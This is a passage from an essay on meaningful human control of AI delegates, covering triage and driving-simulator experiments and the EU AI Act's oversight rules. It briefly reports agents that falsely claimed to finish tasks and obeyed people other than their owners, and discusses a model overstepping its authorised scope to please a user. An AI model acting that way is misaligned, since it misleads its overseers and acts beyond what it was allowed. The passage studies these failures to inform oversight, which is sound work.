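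Kuilman and colleagues find too many open questions to give a simple yes or no to the one in their title, and they expect any answer to suit some users better than others. A person whose beliefs are hard for a machine to represent, or who prefers not to share her data, will get a worse assistant, which fits the finding that digital twins predict typical people best. A user could settle some of the open questions herself by writing an agenda, but not how much her preferences count against other people's if the company has already decided that.

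### How do people do when they are in charge?

Only a few experiments have tried to measure meaningful human control directly. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran one in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds. They asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor in a simulated pandemic. In each session, participants had to send 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds available. They first worked alone and then, in random order, with an AI program in three arrangements:

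- The program gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant assigned some of the patients to the program and decided about the others.
- The program decided about all the patients, following instructions from beforehand.

In the last two arrangements, the program used medical guidelines and the participant's own views on whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count, so it was supposed to act on known preferences.

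A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the guidelines, and overall 54% of decisions complied. Compliance was highest when the participant and the program divided the patients between them, and next highest when the program only gave advice. It was lower when the program decided everything, and not significantly different from when participants worked alone. Some of the improvement over working alone may be due to practice, because everybody worked alone first.

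Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak sign that the human is in control, since a team can comply by coincidence. Their summary reports that participants could exercise more control when they received advice or divided the patients. But neither participants' ratings of their own control nor their satisfaction with the decisions differed significantly between the arrangements. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference. Participants reported less moral strain when the program decided everything, so a person may find it easier to live with a delegate's hard choices than with her own, whether or not she controls the delegate.

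The participants' stated values had no detectable effect on the decisions, even when they worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questions failed to capture what people cared about. If so, the program acted on a poor record of its principals' preferences, and no division of labour could have fully made up for that.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 drivers in a simulator. The car kept a constant speed and steered itself past slower traffic, but in each automated drive it headed for a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In one mode, the driver and the car applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, the car stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, and resumed about a second after she stopped turning it.

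The more the driver and the car pushed the wheel in different directions, the less the driver felt the car understood her. Drivers also said they had less control when the car's intentions differed from theirs, when they felt unsafe, or when the wheel resisted them. They reported more control when the car gently guided them in the direction they already wanted to go. George and colleagues recommend making it effortless for drivers to intervene and making it clear who is steering.

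These recommendations are sensible and suggest that people notice when a delegate is hard to correct. But feeling understood is weak evidence of control, because a car that took the driver's preferred route by coincidence would also feel cooperative. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

Both experiments were short, so they couldn't show how years of delegation affect the person in charge. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that delegation stays legitimate only if it preserves people's practical ability to supervise and judge. If Ines stops going to sales, she may eventually be unable to tell whether Tom has bought well, and so not know when to use the right she still has to overrule him.

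### What the law requires and what companies should test

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers must design their systems to allow this oversight, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign competent people to it.

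Baum and colleagues argue that a normative agenda fits these rules and that the rules may even call for one, since Article 14 requires effective oversight and watching an autonomous program in real time isn't effective. They leave open whether writing an agenda might modify the system so much that the law would treat the organisation that wrote it as a provider. A program that only manages a professor's correspondence may not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it.

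Article 14 covers much of what a principal needs in order to know and correct her delegate, but it doesn't require the system to respond to her preferences in particular. The overseer may be an employee carrying out her employer's policy, and she could meet every requirement while having no say in what the system is for. That is reasonable for a law meant to prevent harm, but it means a system can comply without being under the control of the person using it.

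An amending law has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Baum and colleagues doubt that current systems are ready. They cite a study that tested AI agents in use and found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They conclude that organisations should put off using software for high-risk work until it can support proper oversight. They don't claim that using it before then would always break the law, since that depends on the case.

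The company that makes a system can also withhold it from release. If its internal tests show that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, this looks like a compliance failure in Baum and colleagues' terms, which users can't fix by writing better agendas.

A delegate can also exceed his authority while doing what his principal wants. If Tom sells Ines's favourite print to pay for the drawing, he may be acting on a preference she really has. A company that tests its model only by asking users whether they liked the results could miss this failure, so it also has to test whether the model stays within its limits when crossing them would please the user.
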